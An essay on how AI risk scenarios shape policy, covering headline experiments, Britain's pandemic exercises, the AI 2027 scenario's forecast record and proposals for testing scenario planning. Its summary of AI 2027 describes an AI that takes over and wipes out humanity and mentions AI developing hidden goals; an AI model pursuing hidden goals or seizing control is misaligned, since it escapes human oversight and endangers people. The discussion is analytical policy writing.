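Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

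The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. In the third, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and the effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

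These results are good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about bias or deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage, and the participants came from a paid online panel, not a random sample of the public. The bigger limitation is that a person can worry more about both kinds of harm at once, whereas an agency with 100 inspectors has to choose where to send them. Critics mostly fear the effect on budgets, staff and parliamentary time, which the experiments did not measure.

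### Britain's influenza plan

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register for years. The 2017 edition estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and a new infectious disease up to 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in October 2016. They concluded that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of one, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, later concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024) criticises both the choice of scenario and the failure to learn from exercises,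 which are different mistakes with different remedies.

Planning for flu led officials to assume that the disease would spread whatever they did. They prepared to cope with illness and death, and did not seriously consider suppressing the virus. Cygnus could not have corrected this assumption, because it began in the seventh week of an imagined pandemic, when the flu was already everywhere. Even if officials had carried out all of its recommendations, Britain would still have lacked a large-scale contact-tracing system.

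Other weaknesses had nothing to do with the choice of disease. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of Cygnus's 22 recommendations. Work on some had stopped while officials prepared for leaving the EU without a deal. Participants had also warned that social care might not cope, a failure that would have been as serious in a flu pandemic as it was in 2020.

Earlier in 2016, in a smaller exercise called Exercise Alice, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and how to track infected people's contacts. So they did have a second, fairly relevant scenario, but they made little use of it.

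| Weakness in 2020 | Would more scenarios have helped? | Would acting on the exercises have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No plan to suppress the virus | Yes | Not Cygnus, but perhaps Alice |
| No large-scale contact tracing | Yes | Alice raised the problem for a smaller outbreak |
| Too little spare capacity in social care | No, the flu scenario had already exposed it | Yes |

Hallett wants planners to use a wider range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, she also wants governments to publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six, and to keep all the documents in one online archive. The deadlines take little effort to adopt, and a department that tests its AI plans could do so immediately. Using a wider range of scenarios takes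 more work and, as Exercise Alice shows, achieves little if nobody has to act on the results.

### AI 2027 and its record

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a single path in great detail. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research in 2027 and soon has superintelligence. AI kills off humanity in the "race" ending, while in the "slowdown" ending the company stops in time to regain control.

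AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. The race ending came first, and a second was added to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Because both endings assume rapid AI progress, they cannot show a reader what to do if AI progresses slowly.

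Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Someone can give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, more than in any other year, and still think it 70% likely to happen later. Adding detail also makes a scenario more believable but less likely to be right as a whole. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%.

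So much detail is useful because people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's first year with what actually happened.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
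| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |

Overall, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on how they average. When they counted each prediction separately in February, instead of grouping predictions into categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They had also drawn their graph of METR's time horizons wrongly, so AI progress on that measure was 0.66 times the pace of the forecast they published but 1.04 times the pace of the one they had meant to publish.

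This is a respectable record, and few forecasters publish their mistakes so openly. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and 2025 was the least dramatic part of their scenario. A scenario that predicts revenue correctly could still be wrong about whether an AI will develop hidden goals.

Their forecasts for later years have moved in both directions. The table covers different milestones, so only entries for the same milestone are comparable.

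| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for AGI, with later medians |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo's median is 2029 and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding: Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
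| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all of them think 2027 likely, unless people deliberately slow development |

The press added to the confusion. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the AI 2027 forecasters now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in such articles. The early 2030s date for coding was close to Lifland's view at the time but not to Kokotajlo's. The group's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, reported the April change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

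The November change was the largest. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They looked for the flaw in their model without reaching a firm conclusion, and warned that they had written the update quickly. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and near the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be much less surprising.

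Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it makes the forecast date a poor basis for policy. A minister who planned around the January medians would have expected to have at least three years before AI could automate coding. By November, she would have been preparing for AI that could replace the best researchers within about a year. A rule tied to a measured speed-up would not have needed rewriting whenever the forecast changed. No one has tested whether reading *AI 2027* improves decisions. If officials respond as the transport experts did, those who read only this scenario will favour policies that succeed in it.

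### Who writes the scenarios

Scenario writers can reach legislators directly. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. It therefore matters who else is telling stories about AI and what they leave out.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and calls for international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on the people AI already harms and wants communities to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three kinds of story present the future as largely settled, which narrows the policies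 people consider, and that some lead to central control, some to no rules, and some to the belief that reform is futile.

The comparison helps identify assumptions, but three texts cannot show that a story changed a law. The charge of fatalism also doesn't fit some of the texts well. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, the first text calls for an "off switch" and DAIR thinks people can reshape or reject AI, so both assume that human choices matter.

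Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often prioritizes humanity's long-term future. He writes that a focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there and competing with an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. This could affect which risks companies have to take most seriously.

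Critics can point out that the EU postponed its rules on job-screening software but not those on general-purpose models, although the stated reason was that technical standards were not ready. A unit that oversees the most capable models would also probably concentrate on large-scale risks whoever worked in it. Officials' backgrounds are a reason to watch their decisions but not evidence that any particular decision is biased. Once the office has a record of enforcement, outsiders could compare the number of investigations into catastrophic risks with the number into discrimination or other violations of rights.

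AI companies have an obvious interest in worst-case scenarios, because talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and may draw attention away from harms the company is already causing. Some facts don't fit well with the suspicion that the warnings are self-serving. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the bill dealt with the sort of disaster that AI companies warn about. Many of the people who issue warnings, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Britain's cyber security officials, have no model to sell. Still, even a sincere company can write a biased scenario, for instance one in which the danger always comes from a less careful rival.

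Teige (2026) argues in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that companies should supply evidence and access, while public institutions should decide which risks are acceptable. He points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR admitted that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was desirable. METR's assessment was also the main reason the *AI 2027* group changed its forecasts in November, so outsiders cannot fully check why the best-known scenario now seems to be ahead of schedule.

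### A better exercise, and how to test it

Officials could guard against inflated probabilities by writing down how likely they think the outcome is overall before they read any story. If their estimate rises afterwards, they should have to name what they learned. One group should write the stories and another should judge how likely they are, as in *Dark Speculation*.

Planners should write some scenarios themselves and work with several, including one in which the danger never arrives. The case for writing their own is tentative because it rests mainly on small experiments with students. Outside authors who supply scenarios should state who pays them. At least one exercise should begin before the harm has spread, so that participants have to decide whether to prevent it. A named official should be responsible for addressing each weakness that participants find.

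None of this shows that scenarios lead to better decisions about AI, but a government could test whether they do. It could randomly assign officials to four groups. One would read a plain factual briefing, one a single worst-case scenario, one several varied scenarios, and one several scenarios after a short course in probability. Each official would then divide an imaginary budget of the same size between present harms, catastrophic risks and general defences such as hospital security. This would test the claim about distraction, because officials who gave more money to one danger would have less for the others.

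The experiment would have to be fairly large. If each official made one choice between a flexible plan and a rigid one, the organisers would need about 170 officials per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift as big as the one among the transport experts, from 65% to 50%.

A few weeks later, all the officials would face simulated crises that independent experts had written and kept secret. Only some would resemble the worst-case scenario. If officials who had read only that scenario did better in the crises that resembled it and worse in the others, reading it had narrowed their preparation. If they did better in both, critics of worst-case planning would have to reconsider.
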